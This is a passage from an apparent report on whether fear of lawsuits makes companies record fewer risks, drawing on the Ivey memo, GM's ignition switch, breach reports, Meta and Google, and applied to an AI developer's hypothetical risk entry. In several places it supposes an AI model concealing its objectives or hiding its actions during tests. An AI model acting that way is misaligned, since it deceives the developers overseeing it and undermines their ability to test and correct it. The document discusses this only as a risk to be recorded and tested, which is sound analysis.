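General Motors had a document much closer to the one in the Pinto legend. In June 1973, Edward Ivey, an engineer in the company's Oldsmobile division, wrote a page and a half about deaths in fuel fires. Jalopnik's *The Ivey Memo* reproduces the assumptions: at most 500 deaths a year in GM vehicles, a cost of $200,000 for each, and 41 million GM vehicles on the road. The main calculation was

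(500 × $200,000) ÷ 41,000,000 = $2.44 per vehicle

Ivey rounded this to $2.40. The Los Angeles Times' *Engineer's Memo Returns to Haunt GM* reports a second calculation, in which Ivey estimated that preventing such deaths in future would be worth $2.20 per new car to the company.

Ivey was more careful in the memo than its reputation suggests. He pointed out that nobody knew how many of the victims had died from the fire and how many from the crash itself, and added that a human life was beyond price. People tend to leave out such qualifications when they repeat a number. Jalopnik, for example, presents Ivey's maximum as "roughly 500 fatalities a year".

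Regulators routinely put a value on a life, though GM's critics usually object to doing so at all. Suppose 10,000 people would each pay $910 to remove a 1 in 10,000 risk of death. Together they would spend $9.1m to prevent one expected death, and economists call this amount the value of a statistical life. US transport regulators were using that figure when Viscusi (2015) argued in *Pricing Lives for Corporate Risk Decisions* that companies had been pricing lives too low. It is roughly $1.7m in 1973 dollars, and using it changes both calculations considerably.

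| | Ford's rollover analysis | Ivey's memo |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths | 180 | 500 a year at most |
| Vehicles | 12.5 million | 41 million |
| Value of preventing the deaths, at $200,000 each | $2.88 a vehicle | $2.44 a vehicle |
| Value of preventing the deaths, at $1.7m each | $24.48 a vehicle | $20.73 a vehicle |
| Cost of the safety change | $11 a vehicle | Not given |

Ford's $11 change looks wasteful if a life is valued at $200,000, even with the injuries and burned vehicles included, but at $1.7m a life, preventing the deaths alone is worth more than twice the cost of the change. Ford and GM made themselves look callous by writing the calculation down, but it was also wrong by the standard that regulators later adopted.

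GM fought for years to keep Ivey's memo away from jurors. It maintained that Ivey had written the memo without instructions and that it had not influenced any design. If so, the memo would reveal little about what the company thought. Mother Jones' *Side-Saddle Madness* (1998) quotes a GM lawyer's notes from an interview with Ivey. The lawyer wrote that Ivey "did not do it on his own" and that one manager had "probably" assigned the work, or that another could have. Ralph Hoar, a consultant to people suing GM over fuel fires, called the notes the legal equivalent of being caught with your pants down. The notes undercut the claim that Ivey acted alone, but they don't prove that any executive relied on the memo.

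In 1999, jurors in Los Angeles saw the memo in *Anderson v. General Motors*, a case about six people burned in a 1979 Chevrolet Malibu. They awarded $107.6m in compensation and $4.8bn in punitive damages. The judge reduced the punitive award to $1.09bn, and the parties settled during GM's appeal. The original punitive award, about 45 times the compensation, would be very hard to defend now, because the US Supreme Court held in 2003 that few punitive awards of ten times the compensation or more would be constitutional.

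It is hard to say what the *Anderson* jurors were punishing. Viscusi (2000), in *Corporate Risk Analysis*, attributes the award partly to GM's having explicitly compared fire risks with the cost of design changes. FindLaw's *Gas Tank Fires* says the critical questions were what GM and the rest of the industry knew about fuel tanks when the car was designed. Ivey's memo was evidence of both the comparison and the knowledge, and the jurors had also heard about badly burned children. Researchers can't separate these effects using one verdict, but they can try to do so in an experiment.

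### What mock jurors did

Viscusi asked almost 500 people eligible for jury service to consider a car accident, varying whether and how the manufacturer had analysed the risk. In the working-paper version, Viscusi reports that punitive awards were more frequent when the company had done an analysis. The journal version makes the slightly weaker claim that even a sound analysis did not make punitive damages less likely. If people cared only about whether a safety improvement was worth its cost, a sound analysis should have helped a company that decided against one.

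Participants also awarded more against companies that had put a higher value on life. Viscusi thinks they used the company's own number as an anchor, a starting point that pulled their estimates towards it. A manufacturer that replaced $200,000 with the regulators' higher figure would be taking its customers' lives more seriously, but might pay more in damages if the case went to trial.

However, the experiment holds the company's decision constant. By the arithmetic in the table, a real company that valued lives at the higher figure would have made the $11 change, and some of the people who might have sued would never have had an accident. A company should care about the expected cost of all its accidents, but Viscusi's participants considered only what happens after an accident has happened.

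Viscusi, in *Jurors, Judges, and the Mistreatment of Risk by the Courts*, found that mock jurors made especially large errors in applying negligence rules when the probability of harm was low and the loss was large. Many speculative AI risks combine a low or unknown probability with an enormous loss. A sample of state judges did better than the jurors and were less inclined to think that only zero risk was acceptable. The judge who gave Boeing's directors credit for their records was deciding without a jury.

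Viscusi (2002), in *Punitive Damages*, reports two experiments with mock jurors. In the first, jurors again punished companies for balancing risk against cost, but the size of the award depended on how the economic analysis was presented. In the second, they would not or could not follow model instructions meant to produce economically efficient awards. A defence lawyer may therefore be able to explain an awkward document to jurors, but shouldn't count on the judge's instructions to limit the award.

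These studies have several weaknesses as a guide to real trials. MacCoun points out in *The costs and benefits of letting juries punish corporations* that Viscusi ran the 2000 experiment as a survey. The participants did not spend six months listening to witnesses or argue with 11 other people. Feigenson's *Can Tort Juries Punish Competently?* reviews a book of about 20 related experiments, which found that group deliberation made punitive awards larger and more erratic. Surveys of individuals may therefore understate the danger to companies.

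MacCoun was not surprised that people punish cost-benefit analysis, given the outcry over Ford's decision to reject an $11 improvement to each Pinto. This account of Ford's decision is a legend that Schwartz had debunked nine years before MacCoun, an expert, repeated it in a leading law review. If MacCoun believed it, many of Viscusi's participants probably did too. Viscusi's results may partly reflect their memory of the Pinto story. If so, younger jurors who have never heard of the car could react differently.

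Another reason for caution is that Exxon paid for some of the research in the book that Feigenson reviewed, while fighting a $5bn punitive award over the *Exxon Valdez* oil spill. In 2008, the Supreme Court declined to rely on the research Exxon had funded because of that funding. The results could still be right, but independent researchers would need to replicate them before anyone put much weight on the details.

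For an AI developer, the biggest limitation of Viscusi's experiment is that its companies had analysed a trade-off between safety and cost, and none had recorded a vague suspicion that it could neither confirm nor put a price on. A more useful experiment would give the blackout case to three groups: one with no risk record, one with the original sample entry, and one with the rewritten entry and proof that somebody ran the third test. This would be fairly cheap, and the result would be more useful to the industry than further debate about the Pinto.

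### Meta's two verdicts in 2026

On 24 March 2026, a jury in Santa Fe ordered Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, to pay $375m in penalties in a case brought by the state of New Mexico. The next day, a jury in Los Angeles ordered Meta and Google's YouTube to pay $6m to a 20-year-old woman, known in court as K.G.M., who blamed her anxiety and depression on using their services as a child.

The New Mexico case was mainly about what Meta had told the public. According to Bloomberg's *Meta, Google Risk Big Tobacco-Like Fallout After Addiction Trial* (2026), the jury found that Meta had misled teenagers about keeping them safe from sexual exploitation. Internal research can help prove such a claim by showing that a company had reason to doubt its own reassurances. But New Mexico also had evidence that would have existed even if Meta had written less down. Its investigators went undercover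 on Meta's platforms, and its lawyers used research on Meta's safety features by Laura Edelson, a computer scientist at Northeastern University.

On the question of negligence, the Los Angeles jurors found by 10 votes to 2 that Meta and YouTube knew their designs were dangerous and failed to warn users, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Verdicts against Meta, YouTube reshape legal protections for Big Tech* (2026). Project MYST, an internal Meta survey of teenagers and parents conducted with the University of Chicago, came up at the trial. It found that parental supervision made little difference to whether teenagers could control their social media use, which was awkward for Meta because it offers parental controls as a safeguard.

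K.G.M.'s lawyers said evidence of what the companies knew had swayed the jury. The lawyers were in court and their explanation is plausible, but they are not neutral about why they won. The jurors deliberated for days, and they had also heard from Mark Zuckerberg and K.G.M.

Neither verdict cost much by Meta's standards. The company took in $201bn in revenue in 2025, so the New Mexico penalty equalled about 16 hours of revenue, and the whole Los Angeles award, including YouTube's share, about 16 minutes. The larger threat is the thousands of similar cases waiting for trial. A thousand awards the size of K.G.M.'s would cost $6bn. Lexi Hazam, a lawyer for many of the other plaintiffs, told Bloomberg that the first two verdicts had shown "how powerful that evidence is", and much of it will be used again.

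The blackout tables are based on a single accident, so they leave out this kind of repetition. If thousands of companies use the same AI model, the sample entry could be evidence in every lawsuit over it, including suits about harms the researcher never considered. But an entry that led the developer to fix the model before release would help prevent all those lawsuits.

Edelson takes a more hopeful view of the same files in Northeastern Global News' *Verdicts against Meta, YouTube could be a turning point, experts say* (2026). It is good news, Edelson says, that the companies know the risks well from years of internal study, because they can now work out how to make their products safer. A company that had avoided the research to protect itself in court would have to start without that knowledge.

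Both verdicts may still change. Meta immediately promised to appeal both, and YouTube said it would appeal the Los Angeles verdict. Eric Goldman, a law professor at Santa Clara University, thought the companies had some strong grounds for appeal and that the awards "might be reduced or wiped away entirely". Given what happened to the Ford and GM awards, a jury's initial award should not be taken as the amount an internal document costs a company.

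### How the sample entry compares

Jurors in these cases had different reasons to be angry. The companies had known about a danger, put a price on people's lives, or told the public something their own files contradicted. A document may give jurors one of these reasons without the others, and the sample entry gives them little basis for any of the three.

The sample entry is closest to evidence of knowledge, but it is a weak example. Ford's engineers had seen fuel tanks leak in tests, understood why, and had tested fixes that worked. The researcher who wrote the sample entry had two results that might mean nothing. The entry would become much more like Ford's crash tests if a third test clearly showed the model hiding its actions and the company released the model anyway.

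The entry contains no dollar figure either, but somebody could easily supply one later, for instance in an e-mail warning that another month of tests would cost $40m in lost sales. Plaintiffs would present the two documents together, and the pair would start to look like Exhibit 125. Frontier developers can't entirely avoid weighing risks against benefits. Anthropic's safety policy requires the company to state in its risk reports whether a model's benefits justify the remaining risk, which is the kind of judgement that Viscusi's mock jurors punished. The benefits don't have to be expressed in dollars, though, and benefits to patients or scientists will sound better in court than benefits to shareholders.

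If the marketing department promises customers that the model always explains its true reasons, the researcher's entry doubting this becomes evidence of deception. The sensible remedy is to correct the advertisement. If the company has already warned investors that its models may conceal their objectives, as Anthropic has, there is much less to expose.

In each case, the most damaging document would probably come from a manager who released the model after a clear failure, an executive who calculated the cost of delay, or a copywriter who promised too much, rather than from the researcher. A lawyer who tells researchers to write less is therefore focusing on the least damaging part of the file. The lawyer still has a point, because the later documents look worse when the plaintiffs can show that someone had already warned of the risk.

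### Cases that never become famous

All of these examples are famous because companies lost. When a plaintiff's lawyer decides not to sue because a company kept good records, there is usually no verdict, newspaper story or law review article. Boeing's board papers are an exception, because shareholders sued anyway.

The famous cases could be misleading. Suppose, for illustration, that 1,000 companies with candid risk records each face a claim. In 500 cases, the claimant drops the claim because of the record. Another 480 settle, and 20 go to trial, where the companies lose 15. Someone who looked only at the trials would conclude that companies with candid records usually lose, even though the records ended half of the claims.

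Lawyers also choose which cases to try first. Matthew Schettenhelm, an analyst at Bloomberg Intelligence, thought K.G.M.'s was "probably an exceptionally strong case", because the plaintiffs had picked it from thousands. Its result is therefore a poor guide to how the average case would go.

Settlements can hide documents that would hurt a company's defense as well as documents that would help it. Snap and TikTok settled with K.G.M. before the trial, so that jury never had to decide what those two companies had known. A company with a very damaging memo has the strongest reason to settle before trial. A sample of verdicts can therefore be biased in either direction, and collecting more verdicts would not correct the bias.

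Liability insurers have better data because they see claims that are settled or dropped as well as those that reach a jury. They could compare similar claims against companies with full records and companies with thin ones. Until somebody publishes such a comparison, there is no good basis for replacing the invented increase from 30% to 45% in the first blackout table with a measured one.

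## Whether people write less when they fear outside readers

Engineers who believe that internal documents make companies lose lawsuits may write less, even if that belief is wrong. This is hard to measure because unwritten worries leave no record. Researchers can ask people what they left out, look for instructions to leave things out, or check whether people suddenly wrote less after the legal risk changed. The best evidence comes from companies that have just suffered a cyberattack.

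### Breach reports that lawyers stopped

After a network break-in, a company usually hires outside investigators to find out how the attackers got in. One would expect them to write a report with advice on preventing a repeat. Schwarcz, Wolff and Woods (2023), in *How Privilege Undermines Cybersecurity*, studied how lawyers' concern for confidentiality affects those reports. Between 2020 and 2022, they conducted 69 interviews of 30 to 60 minutes with lawyers, investigators, insurers, regulators and others in the business.

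None of the 23 lawyers always encouraged investigators to write a final report, and about half normally told them not to. One investigator estimated that lawyers asked for a formal report in fewer than 5% of cases, because it would have to "document all the screw ups".

Written breach reports became rarer after 2020, when a federal court ordered the bank Capital One to hand over its investigators' report on a breach. One lawyer said that about 75% of their cases had produced a written report before the ruling, and that more than 75% now produced none. Another had received no reports since then, "because I tell them not to". The ruling is about as close to an experiment as the subject offers, because the work stayed much the same while the chance of a hostile reader rose. But the percentages are one lawyer's recollection, and nobody checked them against case files.

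When lawyers did allow a report, they edited it heavily. One lawyer gave investigators the rule "no adjectives, no adverbs". A former investigator recalled arguing for two or three days with lawyers who objected to calling a server vulnerable. Several lawyers particularly disliked written recommendations. If an investigator recommends nine improvements, the client makes three, and the next attacker exploits one of the other six gaps, plaintiffs can use the report to show what the company should have done.

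Investigators described what companies lost when oral briefings replaced written reports. The people who hear a briefing may leave the company, and nobody can usefully read out a list of 7,000 internet addresses to block. IT managers had used written reports to get money for security from their bosses, which is harder when the advice exists only in a lawyer's memory. Lawyers also made mistakes when they passed on technical advice by word of mouth. They were more willing to allow a written report when the company's defences had been good or nobody's data had been stolen, so the surviving reports were a biased sample, and a company could end up with its best records of the incidents it had least to learn from. Many lawyers thought an oral briefing was enough, though several others disagreed.

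The effect was weaker for the security assessments that companies commission before anything goes wrong, which a risk register resembles more closely. Several lawyers said they toned these assessments down. One received an assessment full of red warnings and told the firm that wrote it to leave it as a draft. But most interviewees doubted that fear of lawsuits stopped companies from commissioning assessments, because the security benefits far outweighed the legal risk. One lawyer said an assessment was also unlikely to describe the particular weakness that an attacker later used.

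This is fairly encouraging for AI companies, although toning down would damage a speculative entry more than a finding about a server. After a lawyer removes the adjectives from the server finding, an engineer can still use the technical details to find the faulty server. Removing the alarming hypothesis from the sample entry would leave only two odd test results.

Schwarcz and colleagues acknowledge that interviews can't establish how common a practice is or prove what causes it. They also did not interview in-house general counsel. Some interviewees had a commercial interest in their answers, since worries about confidentiality bring work to lawyers, and investigators sell reports. The central finding is still credible, because a lawyer who admits to stopping reports is admitting something unflattering. *Lessons Lost* (Woods, Böhme and colleagues, 2023), a companion paper, added commercial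 data and an online workshop to check the findings. It also draws on 69 interviews and shares three authors with the first paper, so its sample is probably not independent.

### The notes nobody took at General Motors

In the cybersecurity cases, lawyers gave investigators explicit instructions. At General Motors, some engineers stopped taking notes because they believed there was an instruction not to, though there may never have been one.

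In 2002, a GM engineer approved an ignition switch that fell far short of the company's specifications. A heavy key ring or a rough road could turn it out of the "run" position, which stalled the car and disabled its airbags. In 2004 and 2005, engineers treated the stalling as a nuisance for customers, not a safety problem.

In January 2008, GM held a training session for engineers who worked on interior trim. Most of the session covered past recalls, but the last dozen slides were about writing. The slides are public as an exhibit to NHTSA's *Consent Order*, the US road safety regulator's 2014 settlement with GM. GM told the engineers to write "only on fact, without judgmental adjectives and speculation", and to imagine how they would feel if a newspaper reported their words. It showed them headlines about Ford and a DaimlerChrysler memo that lawyers had used against that company at trial.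 The engineers must have understood that GM was worried about journalists and opposing lawyers reading what they wrote.

One slide listed 69 words and phrases to avoid. Few engineers would have needed some of them, such as "Kevorkianesque" and "rolling sarcophagus", but the list also included "catastrophic", "dangerous", "failure", "problem", "safety" and "serious". Another slide gave suggested substitutes.

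| Word to avoid | GM's substitute |
|---|---|
| Problem | Issue, condition, matter |
| Safety | Has potential safety implications |
| Failed | Broke and separated 10mm |
| Bad | Above, below or exceeds specification |
| Defective | Does not perform to design |

Some of this was good advice. "Broke and separated 10mm" gives an engineer more information than "failed". But a manager who reads about a "condition" has less reason to act than one who reads about a "problem". The word "defect" also has legal consequences, because a carmaker that decides a vehicle has a safety defect must notify the regulator within five working days.

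GM had also reviewed ten weeks of safety comments by employees who drove company cars, and judged that 34% contained inappropriate language, including subjective comments and opinions. It praised a driver for timing a fault in the windscreen wipers. Its examples of unhelpful comments included "This is a lawsuit waiting to happen" and a driver's belief that the wheels were too soft and weak and could cause a serious problem. The comment about the wheels described a speculative risk, and somebody could have asked the driver what prompted it, but GM used it to teach others what not to write.

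But GM also told the engineers in this training to make sure that someone addressed and closed out any product risk they identified.

Cars with the switch stayed on the road for another six years. GM recalled the first of them in February 2014, and the recall eventually covered about 2.2 million vehicles in the United States. By then the company had identified at least 54 frontal crashes, with more than a dozen deaths, in which the switch may have kept the airbags from opening. Its board hired an outside lawyer, Anton Valukas, to find out why the recall had taken so long. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Valukas report on GM's fatal ignition switch flaws*, his inquiry involved more than 350 interviews and 41 million documents.

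Valukas (2014), in *Report to Board of Directors of General Motors Company*, found that some employees took no notes at critical safety meetings because they believed GM's lawyers did not want any. For many meetings, GM had no clear record of who attended or what they decided. *GM Ignition Switch Debacle*, an account by the safety consultancy Aerossurance, reports that Valukas called the supposed ban on notes an "urban myth". If so, a rumour could keep employees from writing things down even after a company had withdrawn every instruction to write less.

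Valukas could establish what employees believed and which records were missing, but not that better notes would have brought an earlier recall. Whether GM's culture was to blame was "difficult to ascertain". There were plenty of other causes:

- Engineers had not understood that a stalled car's airbags would not open.
- GM had been cutting costs, and one team that handled safety data shrank from eight people to three.
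- Anyone who wanted to change a part that several models shared became responsible for the cost in all of them.
- GM had quietly redesigned the switch without giving it a new part number, which confused later investigators.

The 2008 training also cannot fully explain the delay, because engineers had misclassified the fault at least two years earlier. Missing notes may have made that mistake harder to correct, but they did not cause it. The Center for Auto Safety (2014), a consumer group, accused Valukas of omitting evidence that senior managers had regarded stalling as a safety defect. If the group was right, honest misunderstanding explains less of the delay.

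In the settlement, GM admitted that it had failed to report the defect on time and paid $35m, the maximum penalty for a related series of violations. It also agreed to training that would disavow statements like those in the slides that diluted "the safety message", and agreed not to delay a meeting about a possible recall on the grounds that it has not found the precise cause of a defect. Both commitments outlast the order's three-year term. The commitment on meetings would be useful for speculative risks in any industry, because people often postpone discussing a danger until someone can explain it.

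### Google's disappearing chats

In August 2024, Judge Amit Mehta ruled that Google had illegally maintained a monopoly in online search. He found that the company had for years told employees not to use terms such as "market share" and "dominance". The US Justice Department had also complained that a training programme called "Communicate with Care" taught employees to copy lawyers into ordinary business e-mails so that Google could claim privilege. Mehta did not sanction Google, but wrote that it had trained its employees, "rather effectively", not to create bad evidence.

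For years, Google automatically deleted many of its internal chats after 24 hours unless an employee changed the setting. Google kept this default after Epic Games sued it in 2020, and largely left employees to decide which chats to preserve. The judge, James Donato, saw surviving messages in which employees reminded one another that chat history was on or suggested moving a sensitive conversation elsewhere. Google changed its practice in early 2023, but the judge still instructed jurors about the missing chats.

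The surviving messages are unusually direct evidence that people chose where to write based on who might read it later. But they don't show that people wrote less overall. Some employees probably wrote more freely in a chat that would be deleted the next day, although a colleague who joined the project a month later could learn nothing from it.

The rulings also concerned Google's search and app-store businesses rather than AI safety or its AI laboratory, Google DeepMind. An employee can report how many people use a product without writing "market share", but would find it harder to describe the suspicion in the sample entry without a word like "conceal".

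### Research at Meta after the leaks

In 2021, Frances Haugen, a former product manager at Facebook (now Meta), leaked internal research on how Instagram can harm teenage girls. Four current and former employees allege that the company changed its rules for research on sensitive topics, such as children, race and harassment, six weeks after the leak (Silberling (2025), *Meta suppressed children's safety research, four whistleblowers claim*). *Former Meta researchers*, a news report on a Senate hearing, describes internal documents that include advice to "be mindful" about how researchers framed studies. Meta suggested avoiding words such as "illegal" and statements that something "violates" a particular law.

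Fear of the press could stop even harmless work. *Meta goes into lockdown* (Heath, 2021) describes a talk that a Meta researcher had prepared for colleagues on coping with constant bad publicity about their employer. The company had approved it for an internal conference in November 2021, but shortly before the event the legal and communications department decided that the talk was too likely to leak, and it was dropped from the programme.

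Former staff have since told juries similar things. *Meta whistleblower testifies in New Mexico trial over online harms to children* (Yuan, 2026) reports testimony that Meta suppressed safety research after Haugen's disclosures. In Tennessee, former engineering director Arturo Bejar testified that Meta had kept the main findings of a large study of young Instagram users even from its own employees (Dinzeo, 2026, *Meta restricted internal study showing harms to young users, US jury hears*). Somebody had written up that research, but most of the people who could have used it apparently never saw it.

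Brian Boland, a former Facebook executive, testified in both trials that Meta lost in March 2026. *Meta's court losses spell potential trouble for AI research, consumer safety* (Vanian, 2026) reports his view that the company's internal findings seemed to contradict its public statements. *Meta loses two jury trials over failure to police platform harms* (TechDefused) reports that he also said research teams had once worked with relative freedom but no longer seemed to. Boland left before the leaks, so his account of the later years is an outsider's impression.

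According to AllMind AI's summary of the allegations, Meta denies any pattern of suppression and cites the youth-safety studies it has approved. The timing of the new rules makes fear of outside readers a likely motive, but most of the evidence comes from whistleblowers and witnesses in suits against the company. A court in Washington ordered Meta to hand over four internal documents about lawyers' advice to researchers, and these are harder to dismiss. Meta could settle part of the argument by publishing how many studies its staff proposed on each topic, and how many it approved, before and after October 2021.

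Other companies have more reason to copy Meta's restrictions now than after the March verdicts, because Meta's recent penalties had come to $42bn by October 2026 (Olson, 2026, *Meta's $42B in penalties is a warning to AI*).

### Hospitals that learned from lawsuits

Doctors have long complained that malpractice suits make it dangerous to discuss mistakes. Joanna Schwartz, a law professor at UCLA, tested this claim in *A Dose of Reality for Medical Malpractice Reform* (2013). She surveyed more than 400 people who managed risk, claims or quality in American hospitals, and interviewed 35 in depth. Hospitals had become more open about errors, with patients and among their own staff, although patients could still sue. More than 80% of the hospitals had a policy of apologising to patients for errors.

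More than 95% of the hospitals also used information from lawsuits in their safety work. Some claims revealed errors that staff had never reported, and the evidence lawyers gathered could supply details missing from the hospital's own review. General Motors also learned from a lawsuit. Staff had wondered whether a change to the switch explained why cars from 2008 onwards had fewer problems, but the engineer responsible denied any change. GM learned of the change in April 2013, after an expert working for people suing the company X-rayed old and new switches.

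The study is good evidence that liability need not produce silence, but it has weaknesses. People who run safety programmes may overestimate how open their hospitals are. Many states also keep some hospital safety reviews out of malpractice trials, so hospitals became more open partly under legal protection that an AI company's risk register doesn't have. The study also doesn't show how open hospitals would have been if nobody could sue them.

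The difference between hospitals and breached companies may come from how often each expects to be sued. A large hospital faces claims every year, employs people to reduce them, and can spot a pattern across dozens of similar injuries. A breached company is usually preparing for one lawsuit, directed by a lawyer it hired for that purpose. A frontier developer with millions of users resembles the hospital when its models give bad medical advice. But the developer has no past claims to learn from for a catastrophe that has never happened, and its lawyers will probably think more like the breached company's.

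### What is known about AI developers

Direct evidence from AI companies is weaker. In autumn 2026, OpenAI dismissed several safety researchers over an alleged "breach of trust". The researchers said their dismissal would make safety staff afraid to raise concerns, and OpenAI defended the decision (CBS News, *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"*). Koch, who helps AI whistleblowers, argues in *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* (2026) that the firings show the danger of leaving safety to the companies.

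The researchers were predicting how their former colleagues would behave, and it is too early to know whether they were right. They also described a fear of being fired, while a defence lawyer worries about lawsuits. If courts could not use the sample entry, someone who had left it out for fear of a plaintiff might write it, but someone who feared being fired would still have the same reason to leave it out.

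Limits on publication are easier to document, but companies often impose them for other reasons. The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that Google DeepMind had tightened its vetting of research papers and was holding back some work on generative AI for six months. Researchers there attributed the change mainly to competition. A paper delayed for this reason has already been written, and colleagues can usually read it.

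Similarly, the redacted appendix title in Anthropic's risk report is evidence that Anthropic keeps some things from the public, but also that somebody wrote the appendix. Court exhibits have a related bias, because they contain only what people did write. Greg Brockman's diary, which came up in Elon Musk's suit against OpenAI, shows that some senior people keep candid records even at a company that others are likely to sue. An Anthropic team leader has publicly put the risk of human extinction above 10%, so at least one person there is not too afraid to mention a speculative risk.

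None of this evidence compares a developer's risk register with what its staff believed when they wrote it. Without that comparison, an outsider can't tell whether staff left out a risk because they feared outside readers, overlooked it or reasonably decided it didn't belong there.

### Risks that are too vague to log

An engineer can have good reasons, unrelated to legal concerns, to leave out a speculative risk. An entry such as "A model may conceal its objectives" is hard to manage in a register because it is unclear which team should own it and no existing test could prove the worry unfounded. The entry might stay open for years, and busy people stop reading a register with hundreds of such entries.

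Engineers also learn to distrust guesses. GM was right that the driver who timed the wipers gave its engineers more useful information than the drivers who wrote that a car was dangerous. Security can be another reason to write less, since a detailed list of ways to defeat a model's safeguards would be useful to an attacker. The researcher may also think everyone already knows about the risk from published papers.

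The British guidance allows closing an entry as not credible, which deals with part of this problem, but somebody has to open the entry first. Vagueness and fear can also reinforce each other. An engineer may want to drop a vague sentence because it is harder to act on, and a lawyer may agree because a plaintiff could more easily quote it out of context.

A study could separate the two explanations by asking staff, in confidence, which risks they take seriously and then checking which of these appear in the register. The most useful comparison would pair risks that are equally vague but differ in who might sue. For example, a model might hide its mistakes while doing the developer's own research, or while helping to run a customer's power grid. The evidence for the two risks could be identical, but only the second would be likely to lead to lawsuits from outsiders.

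The figures in this table are invented to show how such a study could work. Each figure is the share of staff's worries that is recorded in the register.

| | Harm would fall on the developer | Harm would fall on outsiders |
|---|---|---|
| Specific risk | 80% | 70% |
| Vague risk | 40% | 15% |

With these results, vagueness would be the bigger cause of omission, since it lowers the share of risks recorded by 40 points even where no outsider would have a reason to sue. Fear of lawsuits would also matter, lowering the share by 25 points for vague risks and 10 points for specific ones. Of every 100 vague worries about harm to outsiders, 85 would be missing from the register, but about 60 of those would probably be missing even without that fear. If the two columns were the same, there would be little sign that fear of lawsuits affected what people wrote.

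Researchers would have to ensure that the pairs did not differ in other ways. For example, staff might log fewer risks to customers because they think the product team already logs them. One check would be to compare the register before and after a sudden change in legal risk, such as the attorneys general's demand in August 2026 that OpenAI preserve its records. An incident gives people new dangers to write about, so the total number of entries might rise even if staff became more cautious. But if fear of outside readers were making staff write less, entries about harm to outsiders should fall relative to equally vague entries about harm to the developer.

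It would also help to know where researchers voiced the worries they didn't record. A researcher who thinks a risk is too vague to log has no particular reason to keep it out of e-mail, but one who fears a lawsuit will prefer to discuss it by phone or in person, as some Google employees did when they noticed that chat history was on.

A company that ran this study would take a legal risk, because a plaintiff's lawyer could ask for the results too, and they would include a list of dangers that its staff took seriously but that were missing from its register.

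## Whether analysis under lawyers' privilege can protect candour

A company could have its lawyers commission such a study, or an analysis of a single speculative risk, and then claim attorney-client privilege over the results. Most firms can do this today because it requires no new legislation. But privilege protects less than many engineers assume, and it often keeps the analysis from the people who need it.

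### Who asks whom, and for what purpose

Suppose the developer in the blackout example wants a frank assessment of whether its model conceals its objectives. The general counsel writes to the head of evaluations to request a confidential analysis, explaining that the company needs it to get legal advice on whether to warn customers or investors. If the company lacks the expertise, its law firm can hire outside testers to help the lawyers understand the evidence. The researchers send their findings to counsel, who adds legal advice and sends the memo only to people who need it, such as the chief executive and the release committee.

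The modern rule comes from *Upjohn v. United States* (1981). Accountants found that a foreign subsidiary of the drug maker Upjohn had paid foreign officials to win business. The general counsel sent managers abroad a questionnaire and interviewed dozens of employees, and the tax authorities demanded the answers. The Supreme Court rejected an appeals court's view that the privilege covered only senior people who could act on the lawyers' advice, because more junior employees often have the information a lawyer needs. It stressed that the employees had answered on their superiors' orders, about matters within their jobs, knowing that the company wanted legal advice, and that the company had kept the answers confidential. A safety researcher who answers the general counsel's questions could meet all these conditions.

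Work-product protection can cover a document prepared because litigation was expected, even if no lawyer wrote it. But it is weaker than attorney-client privilege, because an opponent can obtain factual material by showing a substantial need for it and no reasonable way to get the equivalent elsewhere. Courts protect a lawyer's own opinions and strategy much more strongly.

Speculative risks fit this test badly. When the researcher writes the sample entry, nobody has suffered any harm or threatened to sue, and a general awareness that people sue AI companies isn't enough. The company could argue that it expected a lawsuit over concealed objectives, but then its duty to preserve documents on the subject would normally have begun by the same date, and it would struggle to defend deleting relevant chats after that.

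### What the other side can still get

Privilege covers what an employee tells a lawyer, but not the underlying facts. In the blackout case, the families' lawyer couldn't ask the researcher, "What did you tell the general counsel about the tests?" But the lawyer could ask, "Did the model leave steps out of its plan?" and probably also, "Did you suspect in March that it was hiding something?" The researcher would have to answer truthfully even if the suspicion was written down only in a privileged memo.

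Companies often claim privilege over more than the rule protects. In 2024, a federal court in California examined 14 documents that the online retailer Zazzle wanted to protect. The court's *Order Following Review of In Camera Documents* found that some redactions covered factual statements or messages with only a business purpose. Facebook and its law firm argued that privilege and work-product protection covered the company's entire investigation of apps that could access users' data. A magistrate judge rejected this argument, and ABA Journal's *Judge sanctions Facebook and BigLaw firm* reports that the trial judge later penalised both for their conduct in the dispute.

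If researchers think through a worry with a chatbot before taking it to a lawyer, the chat may not be protected. Bradley Heppner, a financial executive facing fraud charges, used the consumer version of Claude to prepare documents and then sent them to his defence lawyers. In February 2026, Judge Jed Rakoff ruled that neither attorney-client privilege nor work-product protection applied. O'Melveny's *S.D.N.Y. First-of-its-Kind Ruling* (2026) gives as two of the reasons that the exchanges with Claude weren't confidential and that no lawyer had directed them. A company's own secure system might keep such exchanges confidential, but a lawyer would still need to have requested the work.

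The hardest cases involve documents with both a legal and a business purpose. The military contractor KBR investigated whether it had defrauded the US government in wartime Iraq by inflating costs and accepting kickbacks. A trial judge ordered KBR to disclose the investigation because the company had acted under "regulatory law and corporate policy" (quoted by the D.C. Circuit, 2014). The appeals court overturned the order. Westlaw's *In re Kellogg Brown Root Inc* (2023) summarises the appeals court's rule that an investigation required by a compliance programme can still be privileged if legal advice was "a primary purpose".

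That would help an AI company whose safety policy or state law obliges it to assess a risk. Federal courts in California apply the Ninth Circuit's stricter test, which looks for *the* primary purpose of a communication. The Ninth Circuit has left open whether "a primary purpose" could ever be enough. A developer analyses a model's possible concealed objectives mainly to decide what to test and whether to release the model, so a judge could easily conclude that the developer would have needed the same analysis even if lawsuits did not exist.

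### How Capital One lost its report

The bank Capital One lost protection for its breach report in much this way. In 2019, an intruder obtained data on about 106 million of the bank's customers and applicants. Capital One hired the law firm Debevoise & Plimpton, and the two signed an agreement under which the security company Mandiant would investigate at the lawyers' direction and report to them. On paper, the investigation was set up as a privileged one should be.

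But Capital One had kept Mandiant on retainer since 2015. Mandiant's existing contract included help with security incidents, and the new agreement covered the same kinds of work on the same payment terms. The bank had classed the retainer as a "business critical" expense and only later moved the cost of the investigation to the legal budget. After Mandiant delivered the report to Debevoise, copies went to about 50 employees, the board, four regulators and the bank's accountants.

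Customers sued and asked for the report, and Capital One claimed work-product protection. The magistrate judge accepted that the bank expected litigation after such a large breach. But in May 2020 the judge ordered the bank to hand the report over, because it couldn't show that Mandiant would not have written a substantially similar report without the prospect of litigation. A district judge upheld the order the following month.

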